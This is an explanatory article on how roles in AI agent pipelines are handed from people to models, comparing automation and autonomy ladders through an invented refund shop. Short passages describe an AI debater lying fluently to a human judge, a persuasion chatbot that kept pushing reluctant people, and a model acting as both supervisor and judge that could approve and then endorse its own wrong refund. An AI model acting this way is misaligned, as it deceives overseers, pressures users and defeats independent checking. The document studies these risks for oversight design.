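# Levels of automation in AI agent pipelines: replacing human roles with models in stages

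## Roles, pipelines and levels of automation

An AI agent pipeline is a job divided into roles that pass work to one another in a set pattern. For example, one role might be to draw up a plan and another to carry it out. Either a person or an AI model can fill a role. Some evaluations grade a pipeline by which roles models fill. These grades are usually called levels, and the idea behind them is almost fifty years old. Engineers drew up an early scale of this kind for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Some evaluations use staged replacement, in which models take over the roles from people step by step, with a measurement after each step.

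### Models, agents and roles

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it on vast amounts of writing, and it learns from the patterns in that writing how to answer questions, follow instructions and write code. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can describe a photograph. Neither can act on the world by itself. An agent is a model that somebody has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, and set to work towards a goal.

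Definitions of "agent" vary in strictness. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, uses six properties from earlier work by Bommarito and colleagues. A system has minimal agency if it pursues a goal, receives information from its surroundings and can affect them. It is fully agentic if it also repeats that cycle, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. By this test, a model that turns one photo into one description is not an agent because it changes nothing outside itself, though it can still fill a role in a pipeline.

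A role is a position in the pipeline with its own inputs, permitted actions and outputs. Either a person or a model can hold it, so a model can replace a person in one role while the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, describes systems in which language models hold all the working roles. The system breaks a user's goal into smaller tasks, assigns each to an agent with a dedicated role, and combines the results. Händler argued for dividing the work because single models of the time lost consistency over long chains of reasoning. That reason is much weaker now that models have improved a great deal, but the division also lets an evaluator change one role at a time and observe the effect.

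### A refund pipeline

An invented online shop gives refunds for goods damaged in the post. A customer reports that a £40 lamp arrived broken and attaches a photo. The observer describes the photo in writing: glass shade, one crack from rim to base, packaging not visible. The planner reads the description and the customer's message, checks the shop's rules and decides what to do, such as refund the full price or ask for a second photo. The supervisor sees the plan and can approve or stop it. If the supervisor approves it, the executor marks the order as refunded in the order database, which triggers the payment. The judge then scores the outcome by checking whether a refund was right under the rules and whether the database entry is correct.

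The planner never sees the photo, so if the observer doesn't mention that the crack has old glue in it, the planner will refund a lamp that the customer broke and mended last year. The executor won't have the information it needs to object. Only a supervisor who opens the photo could catch the mistake. So the pipeline's results depend on what information each role receives as well as on who fills it.

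The shop could begin with people in every role and end with models in every role. This is one possible path:

| Role | All-human | First handover | Second handover | All-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | person | person | person | model (in tests) |
| Observer | person | model | model | model |
| Planner | person | person | model | model |
| Executor | person | model | model | model |
| Judge | person | person | person | model |
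| Supervisor | person | person | person | model |

Each column is a level, and the columns in order form a ladder. This order is only an example; a shop with a good rulebook and blurry photos might automate the planner's role before the observer's. In real use the customer remains a person, and a model plays the customer only to test the pipeline without real customers. The first column also provides the all-human baseline, which is the result when people fill every role under the same rules, with the same information and tools. Without this baseline, a shop whose all-model pipeline gets nine refunds in ten right cannot tell whether its staff would have done better.

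### Automation, autonomy and capability

The table records who does the work. It leaves open who makes the decisions, and how good the work is.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead without the driver using the pedals. The driver still chooses when to turn it on, steers, watches the road and takes over when necessary. SAE International (2021), the engineering body that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, places adaptive cruise control at Level 1, the lowest level with sustained automation.

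A system is more autonomous when it makes more of the decisions about the work without human involvement. *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (National Academies, 2020) distinguishes automated equipment, which follows a rigid set of rules and leaves all other decisions to an operator, from autonomous systems, which can form several courses of action and select one.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can run at two levels of automation with the same equipment. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes the two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes within about 15 seconds. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Crews typically left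 the system in automatic mode, and the paper links the friendly-fire incidents to problems in that mode, since 15 seconds was too short to sort out the false targets that appeared on the radar when other batteries were nearby. The US Army also admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training and that its procedures for automatic mode were unclear, so the mode alone probably does not explain the incidents.

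The refund shop could make the same change in an afternoon by letting refunds go out unless the supervisor objects within an hour. The table would still show a person in the supervisor's row, but how often that person intervenes would change. An intervention is any human act during a run that alters its course, such as an approval or a restart.

Capability is how well a system can do a task, regardless of how much freedom it has. A high level of automation is weak evidence of capability. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades, count as Level 4 on the driving scale, one below the top, because nobody on board has to be ready to take over. But they run on a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature needs a person ready to take over, yet it may have to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather, which SAE International considers much harder technically.

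SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for driving. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to decide independently, but casual usage broadened it to cover everything a system does, until it meant much the same as "automated". The title of a scale of automation levels is therefore a poor guide to what the scale measures, and it is safer to look at what changes from one level to the next.

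### The scales that came before agents

Designers traditionally assigned each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) needed finer distinctions in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Much of the report concerns supervisory control, in which a person gives commands from time to time and a computer runs the equipment in between.

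Their scale has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer share the work of making a decision and acting on it. At the lowest level, the person makes every decision. Slightly higher, the computer offers options. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. This is roughly the difference between the Patriot's two modes. At higher levels, the person learns what happened only afterwards, if at all. Cummings and colleagues place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6, so at the top four levels the machine operates largely without people.

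Liu and colleagues trace graduated levels back to this report, and later agent ladders have kept its basic form, a single ordered list with human approval and human veto as separate levels. Such a list implies that each higher level gives more of the same thing. Experiments with human operators give some reason to doubt this. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared intermediate divisions of labour in a control task and found that performance was worse when the person and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

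Cummings and colleagues describe a smaller case, from preliminary work on two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The level 2 display gave operators detailed information with simple filtering. The level 3 display used a search algorithm to narrow the options and showed them graphically. Military users generally found that the level 2 display caused too much work, but felt that the level 3 display lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem fully. The displays also differed in their graphics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra automation.

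A single number also describes a system poorly when its parts are automated to different degrees. In the refund shop, a model might describe every photo unaided while a person makes every decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage gets its own level, so the result is a profile of four levels. The shop's observer belongs mostly to acquisition, its planner to analysis and decision, and its executor to implementation. If models were the observer and executor and a person were the planner, the shop would score high on acquisition and implementation and low on analysis and decision.

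Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They add that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. A human planner who used to look at photos and now reads a model's descriptions of them has a different job, even though the table still lists the planner as a person. Some agent taxonomies also grade a system part by part. Händler, for instance, assigns separate levels to twelve aspects of a multi-agent system. How finely to divide a system remains a matter of judgment. In 2003, Miller and Parasuraman proposed that designers divide the four stages further into sub-tasks, each with its own level.

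The driving levels are the best known of these scales. They grade a single driving feature, such as a motorway pilot, by how its design divides the work between the feature and the person. The work consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and performing the fallback, which is what must happen when the feature can no longer continue. It does not include choosing the destination or route.

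| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | driver | driver | driver | any |
| 1 | feature does one, driver the other | driver | driver | limited |
| 2 | feature | driver | driver | limited |
| 3 | feature | feature | person in readiness | limited |
| 4 | feature | feature | feature | limited |
| 5 | feature | feature | feature | wherever a typical driver could cope |

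SAE International attaches several warnings to these numbers. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the feature to do, and no practical set of tests could verify it. A person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of being ready to take over. The numbers label different arrangements, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and a Level 2.5 makes no sense. Except at the two ends of the scale, a level describes a feature accurately only when it is given with the conditions the feature is designed for. A shuttle that runs only within an airport can therefore have a higher level than a car that drives on the open road.

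Agent ladders have kept the driving scale's habit of defining a level by the part left to the person. The ladder by Feng and colleagues that Liu and colleagues adopt names its five levels after the user, who goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. (That observer is a human who can only monitor the agent, and has nothing to do with the observer who describes photos in the refund pipeline.)

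SAE International's driving scale bases a feature's level on the design meant for production, so a Level 4 feature is still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to intervene. In staged replacement, the level instead depends on who fills the roles during the run. If a person checks every refund before the money goes out, the results are those of a pipeline with a human supervisor, even if the shop plans to remove that person next month.

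## What published ladders count

Ladders for AI agents differ in what has to change before a system moves up a level. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) puts five ladders in one table, and their entries for level 3 have little in common. The entries are a car that drives itself with a human as fallback, a medical robot that carries out a plan a person selected, an AI system whose actions a person could veto, a program in which a language model picks one action from a fixed menu, and tasks lasting up to a few hours.

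Most ladders count one of five things: the functions that machines perform, the part left to the user, control over the workflow and its results, the human involvement a task needs, or the demands of the task. The same refund pipeline can be near the top of one ladder and low on another.

### Functions and roles filled by machines

The simplest measure is the share of a system's functions that are automatic. This is the definition of *degree of automation* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under this definition, anyone who gives the figure must state the limits of the system and weight the functions. Operation is fully automatic if every function except switching on and off is automatic, and semi-automatic otherwise.

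Both conditions change the figure for the same pipeline. Suppose models are the observer, planner and executor in the refund pipeline, while people are the customer, judge and supervisor. Counting all six roles gives 3/6, or 50%. But the customer isn't part of the shop's system, and the judge only scores tests. Leaving out those two roles gives 3/4, or 75%. If staff used to spend two minutes per refund on observing, five on planning, one on executing and two on supervising, weighting the four remaining roles by time gives 8/10, or 80%.

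Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, applied the IEC idea to language models that run factory equipment. Xia assesses orchestration, or turning a request into an ordered series of steps, separately from execution, or carrying out those steps. Separating the two is useful because a model could write the whole plan and leave people to carry it out. Each step's execution is physically automated (a robot moves something), digitally automated (a program queries a database) or manual. Xia looks at how the steps divide among these categories and doesn't calculate a single percentage. In one test with 50 requests, 88% of the sequences that the models planned ran successfully and achieved their goals. That figure measures the models' planning capability rather than the degree of automation.

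A fraction also hides which functions are automatic. Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, avoid this by labelling each role. Their system, CollabToolBuilder, writes small programs that help to produce scientific documents, and they tried it out with ten participants. It has four agents:

- The Coach decides which program to build next.
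- The Coder writes and tests it.
- The Critic accepts it or sends it back.
- The Capitalizer files it in a library, along with a record of failed attempts.

Each agent is automatic, partly human or fully human. A person can step in before an agent runs, for instance by rewriting its instructions or supplying the answer, or can correct or reject its output afterwards. Four roles with three settings each give 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. The labels fully describe a pipeline, but they don't form a ladder because most of the arrangements have no obvious order. For example, a human Coach with an automatic Critic is neither higher nor lower than an automatic Coach with a human Critic.

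The labels can also change during a run. Daull and colleagues propose bringing in a person when an agent's chance of success falls below a set threshold and the expected benefit justifies the person's time. In their system, people set this trigger by hand or with rules of thumb.

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), an older set of household-robot tasks, comes closer to handing over roles in order. It paired people in a simulated home. The Commander knew the task and could look up where objects were. The Follower could move around and handle the objects, but had to learn what to do from the Commander by text chat. The pairs succeeded in about 74% of sessions, and *TEACh* uses the successful ones to build three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In two of them, a model fills only the Follower's role. In the third, automated agents fill both roles, and the Commander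 has to look up what the task requires and pass it on piece by piece.

The two steps of this apparent ladder differ in more than the number of automated roles. In the first two benchmarks, the Commander is a transcript of an earlier human session, so the Follower cannot get answers to its questions. In the third, the two agents have to hold a live conversation. The 74% is also a poor all-human baseline, because the benchmarks contain only tasks that some human pair had already completed.

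*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that rule-based programs completed about 24% of the two-agent tasks when they filled both the Commander and Follower roles. A trained Follower paired with a simple rule-based Commander completed almost none. These results predate today's language models and are mainly of historical interest, but they show that ordinary software can also fill a role. A table that lists only "person" or "model" for each role would omit that option.

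Nobody seems to have published a ladder based only on how many roles models fill in a pipeline. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) sorts language models in science into assistants, collaborators, scientists and evaluators, but its "scientist" is a whole system that plans, uses tools and carries out large parts of a research project, so several pipeline roles would count as one.

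The nearest match is a ladder that grades each agent separately. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, base its levels on four kinds of authority:

| Level | Carry out a task | Break it into sub-tasks | Start new tasks | Change how the team works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | no | no | no | no |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | suggestions only | no | no | no |
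| AL2, delegated executor | yes | no | no | no |
| AL3, proactive actor | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At AL3 the agent can start sub-tasks only within its assigned work, and a person still approves critical decisions. At AL4 it can also change who takes part, the order of the work and the rules.

An agent's level can change from one task to the next, even when its model and job title stay the same. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool in which models act as a product owner, a developer and a quality tester. When the team writes software requirements, the developer and tester only make suggestions to the product owner, so they are at AL1. When the team ranks the requirements, each of them produces rankings that feed directly into the result, so they are at AL2.

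AL3 adds both the authority to split a task and the authority to start a new one. A refund planner that may split a claim for three broken plates into three refunds, but may not start new tasks, therefore fits neither AL2 nor AL3. The scheme also gives no level to the pipeline as a whole. Hasan and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal with a worked example, so there is no evidence yet on whether different people would assign the same levels.

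### The user's remaining part

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. Their five levels divide the work as follows:

| Level | User | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | operator | The user plans and decides. The agent helps on request, or after the user approves its suggestion. |
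| L2 | collaborator | Both plan and work. The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time. |
| L3 | consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
| L4 | approver | The agent involves the user only to get past an obstacle, such as a missing password, or to approve a consequential action. |
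| L5 | observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off switch. |

The paper describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request: to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L3, the agent might ask the user what the final report should be like. At L4, it chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. The developer decides which of these happens, so a very capable agent can be at L1 and a weak one at L5. The range of tools doesn't determine the level either, so an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended is more autonomous, in this sense, than one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback.

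Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a planner model instructs an executor model and the executor repeatedly consults the planner, the executor is at about L3, even if no person is involved. A low level on this ladder therefore doesn't guarantee human oversight, so anyone who quotes a level has to say who the user is.

*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for personal agents that act on someone's behalf over long periods. It has four levels:

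- **L0, human-for-the-loop:** the agent automates fragments of the work, and the user remains involved in both carrying it out and making decisions.
- **L1, human-in-the-loop:** the agent runs longer workflows, but the user steers the key decisions.
- **L2, human-on-the-loop:** the agent makes routine decisions, and the user steps in at a few checkpoints.
- **L3, human-out-of-the-loop:** the agent handles both operations and decisions in the areas the user has delegated. People mostly audit the results afterwards, settle disputes and update the agent's policies.

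One agent can be at different levels in different areas. For example, it might pay bills at L3 and answer personal letters at L1. This ladder also leaves people more to do at its top level than the other one does. Users can revise the agent's goals or withdraw its authority at every level, whereas an L5 observer on the other ladder can only switch the agent off.

### Control of the workflow and its results

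Some ladders also take account of what happens once the agent has finished. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific research, grades them by who controls the workflow, who does the work, who validates the results and who is responsible for them:

- **L0, human only:** people do and check everything.
- **L1, human-led, AI-assisted:** AI helps with limited tasks such as searching the literature or drafting text.
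- **L2, human-verified, AI-executed:** AI does substantial work, such as writing code and running analyses, but people check the results and decide what to accept.
- **L3, AI-led, human-assisted:** AI coordinates large parts of the project, including validation, while people supervise and deal with exceptions.
- **L4, AI-autonomous:** AI can complete research without people for ordinary progress, though institutions may still audit it.

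A longer pipeline doesn't move a system from L2 to L3. A system that takes an idea all the way to a finished paper is still at L2 if a researcher routinely has to check whether the results hold up.

Published ladders therefore grade two well-known systems differently. SWE-agent lets a language model edit and run code to fix reported software faults. The AI Scientist generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Feng and colleagues give SWE-agent as an example of L4 and The AI Scientist of L5, the top of their ladder. *AutoResearch AI* places both at L2, the middle of its own. The two gradings are compatible, because nobody has to intervene while The AI Scientist writes a paper, but somebody still has to judge whether the paper is right.

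Data agents are systems that manage, prepare and analyse data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, modelled their ladder on the driving levels. They divide the work into two operations. Orchestration turns a task into a series of steps, and execution runs those steps to produce an output. The level depends on who does each, and on who answers for the result:

- **L0:** people do both.
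- **L1:** the agent answers questions and suggests code, but people run and check everything.
- **L2:** the agent can use databases and other tools and adjust to what it finds, within a series of steps that people designed.
- **L3:** the agent designs the steps itself for a wide range of tasks, under human supervision.
- **L4:** the agent works unsupervised and finds problems to solve without being asked.
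- **L5:** the agent invents new methods.

The main boundary is between L2 and L3. In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) write that people at this point stop designing the series of steps and start reviewing the agent's plans and outcomes. Above L3, the criteria shift to abilities, such as finding new problems and inventing methods, and a system could run unsupervised for years without doing either.

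A refund pipeline with models in every role and no human supervisor doesn't fit any of the levels. The lack of supervision suggests L4, but the shop's engineers fixed the order in which observer, planner and executor work, which is typical of L2. Händler would call the pipeline's autonomy low, because Händler's levels measure independence from the designers' rules and mechanisms, not from users. Someone who cares mainly about whether a person checks the payments would call it high.

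### Ladders that grade tasks

The Human Agency Scale grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, define five levels:

- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** agent and human are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
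- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues number their levels in the opposite direction from the other ladders, so H1 is the most automated. They stress that a higher level isn't better.

A survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations used the scale for 844 tasks. The paper reports that in 45.2% of the occupations, H3 was the level workers most often desired. But the survey asked how much collaboration would be needed to do the task effectively, so a worker who wants to hand over a task but doubts that AI can do it might well have chosen H4.

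AI experts separately rated the level that was feasible in early 2025. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models have improved a lot since then, so many of those ratings are probably out of date. The definition of H3 also includes the claim that the pair outperforms either partner, which only an experiment can settle. The 1999 control-task experiment described earlier found the reverse when people and a system generated options jointly.

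*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) relabels the five levels A1 to A5 and applies them to systems rather than to tasks. A task's level can differ from the system's. For example, refund claims might need hardly any human input (H2) in a shop where people still do all the work.

In the ladder of user roles, too, the involvement a task needs can differ from the involvement a system has. To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it first without any help, then adding user involvement until it passes a chosen success rate. This test measures the least help the agent needs, but their definition of the levels is based on the involvement the developer designed. An agent that would succeed alone but must get approval for every payment is at L4 by the definition and L5 by the test.

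OS-MAP, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, grades tasks by what they demand of the agent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OS-MAP*, sorted 416 tasks across 15 applications into these levels:

| Level | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L1, reactive executor | carry out single operations that the user specifies, such as a click | 25 |
| L2, deterministic planner | plan and reach a given goal under predictable conditions | 234 |
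| L3, adaptive agent | change its plan when something unexpected happens | 115 |
| L4, global conductor | break down a broad goal and coordinate work across applications | 42 |
| L5, proactive companion | anticipate what the user needs and act without instructions | 0 |

Chen and colleagues show how one job, changing the desktop wallpaper every day, could be done at all five levels, with the agent doing more and the user less at each successive one. *Personal LLM Agents* (2024) had used a similar progression, from agents that follow explicit steps to agents that plan, reflect and finally improve themselves.

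OS-MAP reports an agent's success rate at each level. The best agent in 2025 completed 11.4% of all tasks and almost none at the higher levels, but those scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Agents can hand control to a simulated human supervisor, for example when a website requires a login, so a task's level doesn't rule out human help.

### Grading the refund pipeline

Suppose again that models are the observer, planner and executor, and that a human supervisor approves each plan before any money goes out. The ladders for research and data agents were not made for refunds, but their criteria carry over well enough. One ladder of each kind gives these grades:

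| What the ladder counts | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions (IEC ratio) | 75% | Models fill three of the four work roles, weighted equally. |
| The user's part (L1–L5) | L4 | The supervisor only approves or stops plans. |
| Control of the workflow (data agents, L0–L5) | L2 | Models carry out steps in an order that the shop designed. |
| Human involvement needed (H1–H5) | unknown without a trial | It depends on how refunds turn out with less human input. |
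| Task demands (OS-MAP, L1–L5) | mostly L2, some L3 | Clear claims follow a routine, but a missing order number calls for a new plan. |

The second row is graded L4 on the assumption that the shop is the user and the supervisor acts for it. Strictly, the customer makes the initial request but approves nothing. The two L2 grades are unrelated, since one describes who designed the workflow and the other how hard the claims are.

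The shop can apply the other ladders by inspecting its pipeline and its claims, but to apply the Human Agency Scale it has to try handling refunds without the supervisor. If the models do well alone and the supervisor's occasional corrections improve the results slightly, handling refunds is an H2 task. If refunds regularly go wrong without the supervisor, it is an H4 task.

A small change can move one of these grades without moving the others. If the supervisor has an hour to veto each refund instead of having to approve it, the pipeline moves from L4 towards L5 on the ladder of user roles, but the ratio stays at 75%. If the planner can choose when to call the observer and how to order its steps, the pipeline moves towards L3 on the data-agent ladder, even if the supervisor still approves every refund. If many badly photographed parcels arrive after Christmas, more of the claims are at L3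 on the OS-MAP ladder, even though the pipeline is unchanged.

### Three roles out of six

Even a plain count of roles can mislead. There are 20 ways to choose three roles out of six, so "models fill three of six roles" could describe 20 different pipelines. Two of them have no model-filled role in common:

| Role | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | person | model |
| Observer | model | person |
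| Planner | model | person |
| Executor | model | person |
| Judge | person | model |
| Supervisor | person | model |

In pipeline A, models handle the refund and a person approves it. In pipeline B, staff look at the photo, decide what to do and update the database. One model plays the customer, a second approves or stops each plan, and a third scores the outcome. The shop might run pipeline B to train new staff, or to find out whether a model could supervise them.

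Models fill three of the six roles in each pipeline, so both score 50%. Once the shop opens to real customers, the simulated customer and the judge are no longer used, and models fill three of the four work roles in A but only one in B. However, that one model can stop a refund that a staff member has decided to pay, while no model in A can overrule a person.

Pipeline A is at L4 on the ladder of user roles. Pipeline B has no clear place on it, because the ladder describes a user's part in an AI agent's work, and in B people do the work while a model approves it. The two ladders that grade tasks cannot distinguish the pipelines, because identical claims get the same grades whoever handles them.

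If 90% of refunds are correct, that is mainly evidence about models working under human approval in A, but about the shop's staff in B. B's figure also depends on how realistic the simulated customers are and how accurately the judge scores. If the shop uses the same model as supervisor and judge in B, that model could approve a wrong refund and then mark it as correct.

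## Why roles are replaced in stages, and how to list them

Suppose the refund shop replaces all its staff with models at once, and the share of correct refunds falls from 95% to 80%. The shop can't tell which replacement caused the drop. If it had replaced one role at a time, it could have measured the share of correct refunds after each change. Evaluators also work in stages to test a design before a model can carry it out, to keep people in roles where mistakes are serious, to save staff time, and to get a human result for comparison.

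### Finding the cause of a failure

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) worked in the opposite direction, adding people to a fully automatic pipeline that wrote captions for photos. A detector listed words that matched the photo. A language model, far simpler than today's, turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the photo. A reranker then picked the best caption. Paid online workers found the captions satisfactory for 57.8% of 1,000 photos. Workers then corrected the output of one component at a time, and the rest of the pipeline ran on the corrected output.

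| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| none | 57.8% |
| detector | 68.0% |
| language model | 59.3% |
| reranker | 73.6% |
| all three | 86.9% |

The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker, so the result gave them a reason to change their plans. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850.

But correcting one component can make the final result worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers deleted "computer" from the detector's list of objects because the photo didn't contain one. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it wrote a caption about a person instead. The gain from a replacement therefore depends on the other components. If the refund shop's engineers have tuned the planner to discount an unreliable observer's reports, a more accurate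 observer might lead to worse refund decisions at first.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested how well models execute human plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The best of three small, cheap models succeeded only 36.4% of the time, and the researchers conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. However, the "human" plans were experts' notes that a model had reworded and the researchers had corrected, and they may not have been the best plans for a model to follow. When the agents revised their own plans after trying the website, the new plans looked less like the human ones, but the agents completed more of the steps. Part of the shortfall could therefore come from plans that didn't suit the models executing them.

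An average can also hide the cause of a difference. *Alpha* (2026) compares a language model with a scripted planner in 75 matched pairs of robot runs. The script succeeded in 64% of its runs and the model in 44%. The whole gap came from 15 pairs with one kind of deliberate fault, a corrupted planner output. In each of the other 60 pairs, both planners succeeded or both failed. *Alpha* takes these matching results as evidence that the model's reasoning has no weakness under physical faults, but they may also mean that those runs hardly depended on planning.

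### The Wizard of Oz method

When no model can fill a role yet, a person can play it. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a participant uses what appears to be a machine, while a hidden person, the wizard, produces some or all of its responses. Participants may know about the wizard in advance, but *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotions in customer service, explains that researchers often mildly deceive them so that they behave naturally.

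Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, used the method to build CAL, a calendar program that understood typed English. The work had six steps:

1. Interview 23 professionals about how they keep their calendars.
2. Write the functions that store and retrieve appointments.
3. Let people use the "program" while an experimenter does all the language processing by hand.
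4. Write a first language processor based on what those people typed.
5. Let 15 more people use the program, with the experimenter stepping in when it fails, and improve it after every session.
6. Test the finished program on six new people, with no help from the experimenter.

By the end of the fifth step, the program rarely needed the experimenter. In the final test it handled between 86% and 97% of requests correctly, depending on how strictly errors are counted. The first five steps could not have produced that result, because until then the participants were using a program and a person together.

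The method is still in regular use. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the typical ways to study how people respond to robots. In *PAPEL* (2026), a wizard played an AI assistant for five pairs of parents and preschool children practising English with a toy kitchen. The researchers saw parents and children imitate the assistant's phrasing. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizard watched the participant's screen over a video call and typed messages, which software read aloud in a synthetic voice. The wizard could also play a sound to suggest that a machine was processing.

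A good result with a wizard is evidence that people can use the system, but not that a model can fill the role, because the wizard may understand the participant better than the model will. The wizard's job is hard for one person to do quickly, and *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) describes a platform that splits it among several wizards.

### A language model as the wizard

A language model can also play the wizard, standing in for a more specialised system that nobody has built. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On LLM Wizards*. They used GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to stand in for a chatbot that persuades people to make choices such as buying an electric car.

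In their first study, GPT-4 played both the wizard and the participant in 131 conversations of 25 messages each. This let the researchers look for harmful behaviour before exposing anyone to it. They measured toxicity automatically and found almost none. But the wizard became more repetitive as conversations went on. The average similarity between its consecutive messages, where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.53 in the first part of a conversation to 0.66 in the last. A setting that varied the wizard's wording reduced the repetition, but at its highest value the messages became very hard to read. The two models also swapped roles in one conversation, where the wizard began explaining that it couldn't afford a car.

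The researchers chose the settings that had worked best and ran a second study with 56 people who did not own or lease an electric car. The wizard no longer became more repetitive during the conversation. Across 25 conversations from each study, all with the same settings, the average similarity was 0.48 with people and 0.57 with the simulated participant, so the all-model study had exaggerated this fault.

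It had also missed others. Two experts who read the conversations found that the wizard kept pushing when people were clearly reluctant. It assumed they could charge a car at home overnight, and showed little empathy when they said electric cars were too expensive. People still rated the conversations about 4.4 out of 5, though many realised they were talking to a bot because it typed too fast.

Newer models probably make different mistakes, but the order of the two studies still makes sense. The all-model trial can catch harmful messages with little effort, and a trial with people can then reveal faults that a simulated participant doesn't provoke.

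### Debates with people in every role

People can also stand in for several AI systems at once. AI debate is a proposed way to get true answers from systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The method works only if people are good enough judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed testing this with two human debaters and a human judge, since AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. They called this a variant of the Wizard of Oz method in which the replacements are not secret.

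In such an experiment, one debater lies and the other tells the truth. The experimenters must know the right answer, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check some facts. In a prototype, the debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it. At the end, each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater won most of the informal games.

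Irving and Askell were wary of this result because all-human tests could make debate look safer than it is. A judge could ask both debaters to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for an honest person and hard for a human liar, but an AI system might lie fluently at that speed.

They also found a problem caused by misunderstanding rather than lying. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout. So a test with people can improve the rules before any model takes part, even if its success rate doesn't carry over to models.

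### Costly errors and human time

Daull and colleagues base their threshold for calling in a person on risk and responsibility, and apply it before estimating the gains from automation. Some checks may always need a person, because nobody can delegate the responsibility or the model lacks access to something the check requires, such as sensitive data or a physical test.

A model can still help the person in such a role. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a language model monitored a robot experiment and summarised any errors for the experimenter. Its summaries could be wrong, so the researchers did not let it change the robot's behaviour. The experimenter decided on any changes and could check the raw logs.

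Keeping a person in a role doesn't make it error-free. Daull and colleagues report that their participants often became tired, and that mistaken human feedback early in the process could lead to more errors in later steps. The refund shop might let models approve refunds for £40 lamps and send refunds for £900 sofas to a person, but that person needs enough time to check each claim.

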